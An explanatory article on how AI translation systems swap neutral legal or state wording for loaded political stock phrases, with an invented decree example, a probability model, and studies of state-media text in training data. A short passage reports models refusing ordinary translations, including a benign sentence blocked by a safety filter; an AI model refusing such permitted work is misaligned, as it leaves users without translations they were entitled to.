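# How AI translation replaces neutral wording with familiar political phrases in state and legal texts

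## What counts as phrase drift

Phrase drift occurs when a translation replaces neutral wording with a loaded stock phrase common in the language being translated into. A stock phrase is a fixed expression that recurs often in news, official or campaign texts. It is loaded if it signals support for one side of a dispute, beyond the facts it states. Human translators can produce phrase drift too, but attention has turned to large language models, the technology behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People now use these models to read foreign decrees, statutes and speeches, often with no way to check the original text. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites an experiment that gives some reason for concern. Translations leaned left from Hebrew into English and right from English into Hebrew, though not in every model.

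### How a language model translates

A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. It learns to translate because that text covers many languages and often has the same content in more than one of them. A model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then score its outputs and adjust it towards the outputs that score well. When the scores come from people's ratings, usually through a second model trained to predict those ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

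Google's open translation model TranslateGemma is a fairly typical product of these steps. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google started from Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, and trained it on example translations. People wrote some of these. For others, Google used a stronger model to produce 128 candidate translations of each text and kept the one with the best automatic quality score. Google then applied reinforcement learning with five scoring systems at once. One marks errors and was trained on human ratings of translations. Another penalises any passage that does not sound as if a native speaker wrote it. None of the five is aimed at political loading. Rewarding native-sounding text could in principle favour a familiar phrase over an exact but stiff one, but Google's evaluation measured general translation quality and did not test for this effect.

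Those two scoring systems correspond roughly to two qualities people want from a translation, faithfulness and fluency. Faithfulness, which papers also call accuracy or adequacy, is how fully the translation keeps the source's meaning. Fluency, or naturalness, is how closely it reads like text first written in the target language. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) trace the pair back to the 1960s, when an American review of machine translation rated "fidelity" and "intelligibility". They show how the two can conflict with the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is good English but drops the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. They also prove that the best systems can gain on one quality only by giving up some of the other. This applies to a system's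 output as a whole, and they accept that many individual sentences have a translation that is both faithful and fluent.

### A decree

In this invented example, a decree in Spanish contains the words "personas que ingresaron al país sin autorización". The neutral English is "persons who entered the country without authorisation", which is a little long but fine for a decree. A system might instead write "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented migrants", which are stock phrases with opposite political leanings.

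The political lean of the two phrases is well documented, at least for the United States and for close variants of them. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, treat the two terms in their title as having the same denotation (the people they pick out) but different connotations (what they suggest about those people). AllSides, which rates American news outlets by political leaning, finds that "undocumented immigrants" is especially common in outlets it rates left or centre, while "illegal immigrants" is more common in those it rates right. Some of this difference comes from deliberate political messaging. WKAR's *In Immigration Debate, 'Undocumented' Vs. 'Illegal' Is More Than Just Semantics* (2013) describes a 2005 memo in which the Republican consultant Frank Luntz urged the party to use "illegal immigrant" in public statements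 while pressing for tighter enforcement.

In a decree, the familiar phrase can change whom the rule covers as well as how it sounds. The Spanish describes an act, entering without authorisation, while the English stock phrases describe a status. Someone who entered lawfully and overstayed a visa is "undocumented" in ordinary usage but did not do what the decree describes. Someone who entered without authorisation may since have obtained asylum and no longer be undocumented.

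### Four tests

A translation shows phrase drift to the extent that it meets four tests:

1. **Availability.** The target language had a neutral wording that would have served.
2. **Loading.** The output is more loaded than the source.
3. **Commonness.** The replacement is more common in the target language than the neutral wording it displaced.
4. **Recurrence.** The change recurs in one direction over many passages.

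Availability is one of the criteria because every translation changes something. *Old Concepts, New Ideas* (Cyrus, 2009) reviews half a century of attempts to classify these changes, which translation scholars call shifts. Some are unavoidable because the languages differ. For example, English "trousers" is plural, but French "le pantalon" is singular. Others come from the translator's reading of the text or from the translation's purpose in its new setting. We can learn much about the system only from changes it could have avoided. Cyrus also reports a rule from the Bible translation theorist Eugene Nida that a translator may add words only to make explicit what the source already implies. "Illegal immigrants" breaks that rule in the decree's translation because "immigrants" implies an intention to settle, which the Spanish does not indicate.

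Loading is hard to measure because it requires comparing texts in two languages. The closest existing method comes from research on offensive language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) defines added toxicity as the rise in a toxicity score from source to translation. Its method first subtracts each language's average score, because a classifier may give higher scores in one language than in another. Across 207 languages, the systems tested mostly preserved the toxicity of the source. That is reassuring about insults, but a toxicity score is a poor way to detect loading in the decree, because "illegal immigrants" appears in ordinary newspaper prose and a classifier might well not flag it.

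A cruder method of measuring political loading does not rely on the researcher's judgement. Webson and colleagues label a word by the American party whose members use it most in Congress, and count it as highly partisan if one party accounts for more than 70% of its uses. They concede that connotation covers much more than the divide between liberals and conservatives. The bigger obstacle for translation is that the scale covers only the English wording. A count of speeches in Congress can place "illegal immigrants", but the Spanish wording of a decree needs its own scale, based on the politics of the country that issued it.

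The replacement must be more common than the neutral wording, but it need not be the most common phrase on the subject. This is easy to check for any one pair of phrases by counting them in a body of text, though the result depends on which text is used and when it was written. *'Illegal,' 'undocumented,' 'unauthorized'* (Guskin, 2013) found in June 2013 that "illegal immigrant" was still the phrase newspapers used most, although several large news organisations had by then restricted or banned it. A model trained on text from many years has learned both the older and newer usage. Both English stock phrases almost certainly pass the test, if only because a seven-word description rarely recurs word for word.

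A single example can therefore show availability and loading, given readers who know both languages. With a corpus count it can also show commonness, though not that commonness was the reason for the choice. A single example cannot show recurrence, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so one bad translation may be an accident that a second attempt would not repeat. When counting drift across many translations, it helps to record how often neutral wording became loaded and, separately, which way each replacement leaned. Suppose a system wrote "illegal immigrants" in fifty decrees and "undocumented migrants" in fifty others. It would have mistranslated all hundred, but their average political lean would be near zero.

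### What phrase drift is not

Researchers have counted refusals more thoroughly than any other failure. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the output of eight models on a standard translation test and found that several refused to translate some texts. The triggers were apparently harmful content, copyrighted content, and material that is not ordinary language, such as web links or code. Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for 3%. Those models are now old, but at least one later small model also refused some texts. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B turned down up to 8% of requests on some collections of online posts, and more when the prompt asked it to preserve profanity. Refusal can also depend on the target language. *MultiSlav* (2025) gives the English sentence "When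 the official arrived, the apartment exploded", which was translated into Polish without trouble but set off a safety filter when the target was Czech. Refusals matter to anyone who relies on translated news, but they leave a visible gap, whereas a reader of the English decree has no sign that anything happened.

Added commentary is nearly the opposite of drift. In the same 2024 data, 83% of the outputs with commentary offered several alternative translations, usually because the input was short and lacked context. A system that gave both "illegal immigrants" and the literal wording, with a line on the difference, would have shown the reader the choice. Evaluators tend to mark such output down, and developers often suppress it. Google, for example, recommends prompting TranslateGemma to return only the translation.

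Softening is the reverse of phrase drift, because the source is loaded and the output is milder. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) studies how a model cleans up sensitive sentences when asked only to paraphrase them. Because it tests paraphrase rather than translation, it shows at most that a model can have this tendency. Translating a politician's "ilegales" as "people without papers" misrepresents the speaker, but it falls outside the definition of phrase drift.

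Plain translation errors differ from phrase drift. If the English decree said "with authorisation", the mistake would reverse the rule without introducing a political slogan. Such errors can change a text's stance (whether it is for, against or neutral towards its subject), which is why *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) separates stance-changing errors from bias towards a party. Error and drift can look alike in a single passage, but over many passages plain errors, unlike drift, should scatter in all directions.

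### Hard cases

The definition requires a neutral source, but official texts are often not neutral. Language Log's *DACA litigation, the "illegal/undocumented alien/immigrant" issue, and a surprise* discusses an American court ruling on DACA, the programme that shields from deportation some people who came to the country as children. The judge wrote "undocumented aliens" and added a footnote explaining the choice and noting that other courts, including the Supreme Court, had written "illegal". A faithful translation of that ruling has to keep a loaded term, and it drifts only if it makes the term more loaded. A translation that turned "undocumented" into "illegal" would replace one side's term with the other's, which is arguably worse than drift and needs a separate count.

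Sometimes no neutral term seems to exist. The translation scholar Mona Baker gives the classic example. In 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. English speakers call this the Suez Canal Crisis. The standard Arabic name means "the Tripartite Aggression", and Baker points out that it is practically unknown in the West (Baker 2018, the Portuguese edition of a 2007 article). Each name carries one side's account. On a strict reading, the availability test fails here, so nothing the system writes counts as drift. That seems too lenient, because a translator can still describe an event that has no neutral name. "The 1956 attack on Egypt by Britain, France and Israel" is clumsy, and some would quarrel with "attack", but it is much closer to neutral than either name. The test should therefore cover any wording a competent translator could have used,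 not only single terms. It is hardest to meet for proper names, such as those of disputed islands, because a description can hardly replace the name.

If the state's own English version of a decree says "illegal immigrants", a system that reproduces the phrase is following an accepted practice in legal translation, and any loaded wording was the ministry's choice. The practice is called recognised translation, which means using the accepted official rendering of an official term. Klabal (2023), in *Peter Newmark's Contribution to Legal Translation*, considers it well suited to legal work. Newmark, a British translation theorist, wanted governments to issue glossaries of official translations, but Klabal answers that different institutions translate their own websites, so two government pages can carry conflicting versions of one term. A legal term may also need different renderings in different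 contexts. The official version of one decree therefore does not justify using the same phrase in the next one, unless the law has fixed the term. Anyone measuring drift has to say whether they are comparing the output with the Spanish text or with the ministry's English, because the result can depend on which they use.

### Is the usual phrase faithful or partisan?

These cases reflect a disagreement about translation that is much older than language models. One side holds that the conventional equivalent is the faithful one. Nida thought a translation should read like an original and produce roughly the same response in its readers as the original did in its own. On that view, a translator makes a statement by avoiding the phrase everybody uses rather than by using it. In the case of the decree, this side can also argue from precision. Kwan reports in *Words Matter* that conservatives defend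 "illegal immigrant" as the most exact term because it stresses the violation of law, though Kwan treats none of the labels as neutral. AllSides objects to "undocumented immigrant" as too vague on that point.

*Reframing conflict in translation* (Baker, 2007) takes the opposing view. Its abstract describes translators who "accentuate, undermine or modify" the contested parts of a story, and the article argues that even close, professional-looking translation does not avoid taking part in the conflict. An Arabic translator who renders "the Suez Canal Crisis" literally still promotes one account of 1956, though a footnote or preface could challenge it. Baker's most striking example involves no convention. In the documentary *Jenin Jenin*, about an Israeli assault on a Palestinian refugee camp in 2002, an old man says in Arabic that his home is no longer a home. The English subtitle has him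 say that not even Vietnam was this bad. Baker reads the translator's change as a purposeful attempt to present the assault as a war of aggression. Phrase drift as defined here does not require a purpose, so the term can apply to a language model, for which nobody could establish one.

Asking models to be faithful does not settle the dispute, because both camps claim to be faithful. In *ETHICA-MT*, Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested current models in six languages on translation tasks where ethical principles conflict, and found that most default to representing the source faithfully. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) argues that the ethical choice depends on the text and the situation, which seems right but incomplete. For example, a newspaper summary of the decree can be freer than a translation that a lawyer will rely on.

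Much of the disagreement is about whether a phrase is the conventional translation of the source wording or only a conventional way to write about the subject. "The Suez Canal Crisis" is the established English name for a particular event, so a translator who uses it can at least point to an accepted equivalence, and Baker's objection has to be to that equivalence itself. "Illegal immigrants" is not an established translation of "personas que ingresaron al país sin autorización". English-language newspapers used the phrase when they wrote about the same subject, but Spanish has its own equivalent, "inmigrantes ilegales", which the decree does not use.

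## Theory: why common phrases win

Human translators replaced unusual wording with familiar wording long before computers did. The best-known account of this habit is by the Israeli translation scholar Gideon Toury, in *Descriptive Translation Studies* (2012, first published in 1995). Under Toury's "law of growing standardization", "source-text textemes tend to be converted into target-language (or target-culture) repertoremes". A texteme is an item that has a special function because of its place in a particular text, and a repertoreme is any item in a community's existing stock of expressions. In other words, translators tend to replace what is peculiar to a text with expressions that are habitual in the target language.

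Toury's example is a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about a lawn that runs up from the beach, jumps over sundials and brick walks, and reaches the house "drifting up the side in bright vines". English speakers don't normally say that lawns or vines drift, but the phrase works here because it ends the lawn's run. A German, a French and a Hebrew translator each independently chose wording that goes more naturally with lawns or vines, such as "to climb" in the Hebrew. Each choice is reasonable, but the image is looser in all three translations.

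The decree about "personas que ingresaron al país sin autorización" contains no imagery that translation could remove, but one of Toury's broader formulations of his law still covers it. In that formulation, translators favour "[more] habitual options offered by a target repertoire", and "illegal immigrants" is a habitual English option. The law concerns habit rather than politics, so where the habitual English phrase is neutral, standardisation would make a loaded text more neutral.

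### An objection to the law

Toury also proposed a law of interference, by which features of the source text carry over into the translation. In *On Toury's laws of how translators translate*, Pym objects that the two laws seem to contradict each other. Under standardisation, translations resemble other translations, while under interference they resemble their own sources, so almost any finding confirms one of the laws. For the decree, for example, standardisation predicts "illegal immigrants" and interference predicts "persons who entered the country without authorisation".

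Toury argues that such laws of translation are probabilistic and depend on social conditions. He expects standardisation to be stronger where translation is marginal in the receiving culture, and cultures to tolerate more interference when the source language has high prestige. If he is right, decrees translated into English from less prestigious languages should shift toward familiar phrases more than decrees translated the other way. This is an inference, though, and Toury's own examples are mostly literary.

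Pym accepts the conditions but argues that the motive behind them is to avoid risk. A translator in doubt can reduce the chance of blame by writing what sounds normal, or by following something that somebody else is responsible for, such as the source text or the client's database of earlier translations. Pym cites a small experiment by Lynne Bowker in which translators accepted the database's suggestion even when it was clearly wrong. This explanation does not apply to a language model, which has no client to lose. At most, the model learns from translations that people made under those pressures.

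Pym also criticizes Mona Baker's proposal to study translated English by comparing it with English originals, without the source texts. One such study found that translated English contains more optional "that" (as in "she said that she would come") and cited this as evidence that translators spell things out. Pym replies that many source languages require the equivalent word, so the extra "that" may be interference from the source language, which an English-only comparison could never reveal. Counting "illegal immigrants" in English output has the same problem, because the count combines neutral Spanish wording that drifted in translation with faithful translations of "inmigrantes ilegales".

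### The probability of a translation

For a machine, the pull of the familiar has an explanation that needs no motive. Let x be the source wording and y a possible translation. A system that translates by probability gives each y some probability in view of x, written p(y|x). The probability that x and y occur together equals p(y|x) × p(x), and it also equals p(x|y) × p(y). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

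p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

The source is the same whichever translation the system considers, so p(x) does not affect the comparison. That leaves

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) × p(y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

The factor p(y), called the prior, is the probability of the English phrase before the system takes the Spanish into account. It is high for common phrases, and the wording of the decree does not affect it. The factor p(x|y), called the likelihood, is the probability that the Spanish reads x if the English is y. It is fairly high for "persons who entered the country without authorisation", because Spanish has few other ways to say that. It is lower for "illegal immigrants", because that phrase corresponds more often to "inmigrantes ilegales". The likelihood is a rough measure of faithfulness, and the prior is a rough measure of fluency.

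Engineers call this the noisy-channel model. It treats the Spanish text as an English message garbled in transmission, and translating as recovering that message. *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) traces the idea from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, through Warren Weaver's suggestion that it could be applied to translation, to the statistical systems that adopted it in the 1990s. Those systems had a separate component, trained only on target-language text, that supplied p(y) and was responsible for fluency. Engineers could inspect this component to see how strongly it favoured a phrase.

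A modern language model has no such component. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) still applies the same derivation to language models, but explicitly does not claim that they compute a likelihood and a prior. It argues that the task of predicting text has this structure, so a system that learned the task should behave roughly as if it weighed the likelihood and the prior.

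GPT-4 favors common wording even in tasks that have exactly one right answer, where how common the wording is ought to be irrelevant. When decoding a cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, it got 51% of messages right if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% if it was a jumble of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was not. In one error, the unusual name "Annathon" became "Annabeth". When a model's representation of the input is slightly uncertain, the model substitutes what people usually write.

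The effect outlasted at least one change in how developers build models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) repeated the cipher test on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. Both models are now long out of date, and a model that decodes ciphers better has less need to guess. But the decree has several defensible English translations however well a model reads Spanish, so the prior can still affect which one it produces.

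### The decree in numbers

Suppose that only two translations of the decree's phrase are in play, with these invented values:

| English wording | Likelihood | Prior (per million) | Product | Share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| persons who entered the country without authorisation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| illegal immigrants | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 62.5% |

The neutral phrase fits the Spanish three times as well as the stock phrase, but the stock phrase is five times as common, which outweighs its poorer fit and makes it the more likely translation. This can happen even when the model interprets the Spanish correctly.

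With these likelihoods, the two phrases are equally probable when the stock phrase is exactly three times as common as the neutral one. The surrounding text could therefore decide which phrase wins, because the relevant prior is how common each phrase is in similar texts, not in English as a whole. After "Article 4" and "the competent authority", a good model gives legal wording a higher probability. If the stock phrase is only twice as common in legal prose, its product falls to 0.4 and the neutral phrase has a 60% probability. This would mean that a sentence pasted in alone should drift toward the stock phrase more often than the same sentence inside its decree, which is easy to test.

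The sources of the prior and the likelihood also matter. If both describe the work of human translators, then human translators write "illegal immigrants" in 62.5% of these cases, and a model that does the same is copying them. But a language model is trained on far more ordinary English than translated decrees. If its prior reflects newspapers while its likelihood reflects careful translations, it could replace neutral wording with the familiar phrase more often than the translators it learned from.

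### From a preference to a rule

A system that picks at random according to these probabilities would write the stock phrase in about 62 or 63 of every 100 decrees. A system that always picks the likelier phrase would write it in all 100. Many models have a setting called temperature, and lowering it moves the model from the first behavior toward the second. If each phrase counts as a single choice, halving the temperature from its standard value squares the odds, changing them from 5:3 to 25:9 and raising the stock phrase's share to about 74%. At a temperature of zero, the share is 100%.

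*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) measured this kind of exaggeration on English pronouns in translations from German. It compared random sampling with beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations and settles on the most probable complete one it finds. When the correct translation had "she", the system produced it 35% of the time with sampling and 4% with beam search. For "her", the figures were 33% and 2%. Recall of male pronouns rose with beam search. The model and its training were the same in both cases, so the rarer female pronouns nearly disappeared because of how the output was chosen.

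*To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) found a similar bias in sentence structure. Beam search favoured translations that kept the structure of the source, especially where such translations were already more frequent. The study treats this as separate from any bias in the training data. In Toury's terms, the outcome looks more like interference than standardisation, so the most probable translation is not necessarily the one furthest from the source. Neither experiment tested political vocabulary, but they make it plausible that a modest preference in the model's probabilities can become a nearly uniform one in its output.

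Developers can also change how much the prior counts by giving it a weight λ, so that the system compares p(x|y) × p(y)^λ. At λ = 0, frequency has no effect and the stock phrase's share is 25%. The share is 62.5% at λ = 1, as before, and 89% at λ = 2. The two phrases score equally when 5^λ = 3, which gives λ = ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.68. If the system always picks the higher-scoring phrase, it writes the neutral one in every decree when λ is below that value and the stock one when λ is above it.

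Real systems use such weights. In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) added a backward model and a language model to an ordinary German–English system and gained up to 3.2 points on BLEU, a score of word overlap with a human translation. *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020) describes a competition entry that ranked its candidate translations in this way, with weights found by random search on a set of test sentences. Such a search picks the value that gives the best translations overall, which could be above or below 0.68 even if nobody considered loaded wording. Rewarding a model for fluency during post-training might act like a larger λ.

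Engineers brought the noisy channel back partly to keep translations faithful to the source. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) quotes a description of the problem with systems that model only p(y|x), the probability of the translation given the source: "inputs are explained away by highly predictive output prefixes". Once such a system has written "illegal", the next word may depend more on what usually follows "illegal" in English than on the Spanish text. A separate score for p(x|y), the probability of the source given the translation, penalises translations that fail to account for the source.

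*The Neural Noisy Channel* (2016) reports that this seemed to help with omissions. For example, a direct model dropped the Chinese word for "investigation", while the noisy-channel model seemed to avoid such losses. But in a sentence-shortening task, the noisy-channel model also tended to paraphrase, writing "speed up" where the direct model copied "accelerate". A model can keep the content while changing the wording, and phrase drift often leaves most of the content intact.

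### Rival translations of one sentence

*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) explains how faithfulness and fluency can conflict, even though many people who grade translations have reported that the two go together so closely that raters can hardly tell them apart. Others had suspected a conflict earlier, but Lim and colleagues seem to have been the first to state and test it for single sentences.

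They used p(x|y) to measure faithfulness and p(y) to measure fluency, estimating both with the translation model NLLB-200. Their data came from three collections that included many translations of the same sentences. The largest had 11,219 source passages with about ten translations each. Across each whole collection, the two measures rose together, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.69. Among translations of the same passage, however, one measure usually fell as the other rose. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Presumably some passages are shorter or easier and score well on both measures, which hides the tradeoff within each passage.

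The conflict follows from the formula. A translator normally chooses among a few good candidates whose overall probabilities p(y|x) are about equal. The product of the formula's two factors is therefore nearly fixed, so one can rise only as the other falls. The restriction to good candidates matters because a bad translation can easily score low on both. In a simulation with artificial data, the trade-off was stronger among the best tenth of candidates than among all of them.

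One of their examples resembles phrase drift but isn't political. The English sentence is "I issued you a refund of the book." A German version with "gab" ("gave") scored 25 out of 25 for fluency and 23 for faithfulness. A version with "stellte … aus", the more exact verb for "issued", scored 23 for fluency and 25 for faithfulness. The translation model assigned a much higher probability to the version with the everyday verb.

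Human ratings showed the same pattern in the two collections that had them, with mostly negative correlations within a passage. The simulation also predicted stronger trade-offs for improbable source sentences. The model's own probabilities weakly supported this, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.23, but in the human ratings the relation was slightly reversed, at −0.15 and −0.10. These ratings therefore don't support the idea that decrees must drift more than news because their wording is rarer.

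Passages with a sharper trade-off in the model's probabilities also did not tend to have a sharper one in the ratings (the two correlations were 0.003 and 0.022). So p(y) is only a loose proxy for what readers mean by fluency. Lim and colleagues point to length as one reason, because every added word lowers a text's probability, however idiomatic the text is. The decree's neutral wording has seven words and "illegal immigrants" has two, so part of the stock phrase's advantage would come from being shorter, not from sounding more natural in a decree.

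### Natural compared with what?

Flamich and colleagues derive their trade-off without using Bayes' rule. They score the system's translation of each source text by comparing it with a reference translation, the source or both, and define the system's faithfulness as the average of those scores.

In this account, naturalness is a property of a system's output as a whole. It is measured by pooling all the translations, without their sources, and comparing the pool with a chosen body of text in the target language, here called R. The system is perfectly natural if no critic could reliably tell the pool from R. Otherwise, its naturalness falls as the statistical distance between the two grows. A system that ignored its input and printed random passages from R would therefore be perfectly natural, even though it would be useless as a translator.

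The theorem concerns the highest faithfulness a translation system can achieve at each level of naturalness. Raising the minimum naturalness can only remove systems from the set of all possible ones, so the best faithfulness among those left can stay the same or fall, but cannot rise. Under a technical condition on the distance measure, the curve relating the two qualities also bends so that, near either extreme, a small gain in one requires a large loss in the other.

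This proves only that the best possible faithfulness never rises, so it could stay flat. The claim that there is nearly always a real tradeoff rests on a separate argument. The most faithful possible system would be perfectly natural only if its pooled output matched R exactly. Since R should not depend on which language the texts came from, such a match would be a coincidence.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is. Flamich and colleagues expect it to be mild between close languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger between distant ones, such as German and Japanese. When they plotted human ratings from a 2024 translation competition, faithfulness and fluency improved together among the weaker systems but began to conflict among the strongest. If that pattern holds, better models will not eliminate the problem.

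For political wording, the important choice is which text to use as R. Flamich and colleagues leave this to the evaluator, noting that different fields need different standards of naturalness and that R could be filtered to remove slurs. In their own experiment on translation into German, R consisted of 20,000 entries from a 2024 collection of news text. That is sensible for general translation, but it means that naturalness was measured by resemblance to news text.

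They do not discuss politics, so what follows is inference. Suppose that 10 of 100 passages about people who entered a country without authorisation use a loaded term in the source. Suppose also that R consists largely of partisan journalism and uses a stock phrase in 80 of every 100 such mentions. A faithful system writes the stock phrase 10 times, but a system that matches R on this subject writes it 80 times, so it must add the phrase to at least 70 neutral passages. The same happens if R is full of state prose, which uses fixed epithets for a government's opponents. If R consists of statutes, the effect reverses, and a more natural system is also more neutral.

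A base model has something like an R even if nobody chose one, because its training rewards it for matching the text it reads. The share of that text that comes from state media has to be measured. The way developers grade translations offsets R somewhat. According to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025), most popular automatic metrics lean towards faithfulness, so optimising for them does not simply push the system towards R.

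### How often, and which way

The theory cannot predict how often phrase drift happens. Lowering the invented likelihood of "illegal immigrants" from 0.2 to 0.05 cuts its share from 62.5% to 29%. A system that always picks the likelier phrase would then go from drifting in every decree to never drifting. The same formula fits both cases, so only actual translations can show which one a given model resembles.

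The theory also doesn't predict which way translations will lean politically, because neither the formula nor the theorem has a term for politics. If we add "undocumented migrants" to the example, with the same likelihood as "illegal immigrants" and a prior of 4 per million, a system that samples writes "illegal immigrants" 42% of the time, "undocumented migrants" 33% and the neutral phrase 25%. Most of its output is politically loaded, but its average lean is slight because the two loaded phrases lean in opposite directions. A system that always picks the most probable phrase writes "illegal immigrants" every time. If the two priors were swapped, as they might be with a somewhat different mix of newspapers, it would write "undocumented migrants" every time.

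## Evidence from training data

A model learns how common a phrase is from its training text. The most thorough evidence about political phrases in that text concerns China, where the government sends newspapers scripted articles whose wording researchers can trace. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) follows that wording through six studies, from web pages to the answers of commercial models.

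### Official wording in Chinese web text

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of articles. The first has 530,694 articles printed in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022, which an earlier project had traced to government scripts. The second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries approved news. They call both collections "state-coordinated media" rather than "propaganda" because people also use the latter word to attack media they oppose.

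They then searched for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese pages of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. They scored each page from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences it shared with a state-coordinated article, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample. Among the weakest matches, scoring 0.2 to 0.3, one assistant thought 86% involved copying and the other thought 95% did.

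About 3.1 million pages (1.64%) matched. Among pages that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the state text, and just 12% came from a known government or news site. The researchers conclude that standard official wording has spread across the Chinese internet and probably explains more of the matches than direct copies of scripted articles do. This matters for phrase drift because a stock phrase can spread without the article it came from.

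The paper reports that state-coordinated text is about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia, but the two figures measure different things. The state figure, 1.64%, counts pages on any website that share wording with state-coordinated text. The Wikipedia figure, 0.0402%, counts only pages with a Wikipedia address and misses copies elsewhere. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state text, they found it on 0.13% of pages, which lowers the ratio to about 12. Counting both by web address also gives a ratio of about 41, since 1.65% of pages come from Chinese government or court sites, but that count includes everything those sites publish.

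### Finishing a slogan

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what text their models had memorised. They picked 1,000 twenty-word sequences that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other web pages, gave models the first ten words of each, and compared the continuations with the real endings. A continuation counted as memorised if fewer than 40% of its characters would have to change to match the real ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the endings. With a 20% limit, the rates were about half as high. One model reproduced a run of party slogans about the "Four Consciousnesses" and "Four Confidences" exactly.

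The researchers chose phrases that were distinctive and often repeated, so these rates don't measure how much state media the models have memorised. When they instead took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 widely reprinted articles, the best model completed 26 passages and the worst completed one.

To check whether the models were just completing fixed expressions that any Chinese reader could finish, the researchers also tested common phrases from ordinary web pages, such as website disclaimers. The models reproduced the state phrases at least as often, even though the openings of the state phrases had more possible continuations in a sample of web text. So the models have almost certainly learned some of the state phrases from state-coordinated text. But the test shows only that a model can finish a slogan somebody else has started, whereas in phrase drift the model introduces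 the slogan itself.

### Training a model on scripted news

The third study tested whether this kind of text changes what a model writes. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies of it more training on three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news;
- unscripted news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
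- ordinary web pages, without those that resembled state-coordinated text.

The researchers then trained each copy to answer questions, using the same mostly English examples. They asked 144 political questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o should choose the new answer about half the time. After 6,400 training examples of scripted news, it chose the new answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so.

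When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model without extra training text answered yes, as did the copy trained on ordinary web pages. After 64,000 examples, the copy trained on scripted news answered no and said that China's system reflects "people's democracy". This is probably the paper's closest example of phrase drift, because the training changed the model's vocabulary as well as its answer. However, the model was answering a question, so it had no source text to misrepresent.

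The effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, both of which share some written characters with Chinese in the model's vocabulary. English showed it to a lesser extent. If political phrases follow the same pattern as opinions, Chinese state media should mostly affect translations into Chinese.

Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions, but the experiment may overstate the effect in commercial models. The scripted news was the last large body of text used to train the model, and later text tends to have a stronger influence. The effect also shrank when the example answers were in Chinese, so some kinds of post-training may weaken it. Waight and colleagues describe the mechanism as plausible and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

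### Same question, different language

If state media affects commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the language of the prompt behind each one. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, about the rate expected by chance.

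To hide the original language, the researchers translated answers so that both appeared in Chinese or both in English. The result therefore depends on translation preserving how favourable an answer is, and phrase drift makes that uncertain. But if translation pulls wording towards what is usual in the target language, it should have made the two answers more alike, and the real difference would be larger than the one they measured.

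The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, including Hungary, Thailand and Turkmenistan. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in the country, so local media probably supply much of the political text in that language. The researchers put 4,941 prompts, about 134 per country, to four models in English and the national language, and used a language model to judge the answers. The less press freedom a country had, the more its national-language answers tended to be favourable compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest media, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, while the two GPT models tended to be slightly more critical in the national language.

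This is only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies could have a more innocent explanation, and they base their argument on all six together. They also note that their collections capture only part of the state's influence on Chinese media, so the 1.64% is probably too low, and that nobody has a version of a commercial model trained without such text, which a clean comparison would need. The models in the main tests are now old, but the researchers report the same results for phrase completion and the language comparisons with the newest models available at publication.

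### What a translation test would need

None of the six studies tested translation, although people use chatbots for it. In a sample of political conversations that Chinese-language users had with ChatGPT, 18.4% were requests for help with proofreading, translation or summarising. The researchers tested the models only on questions.

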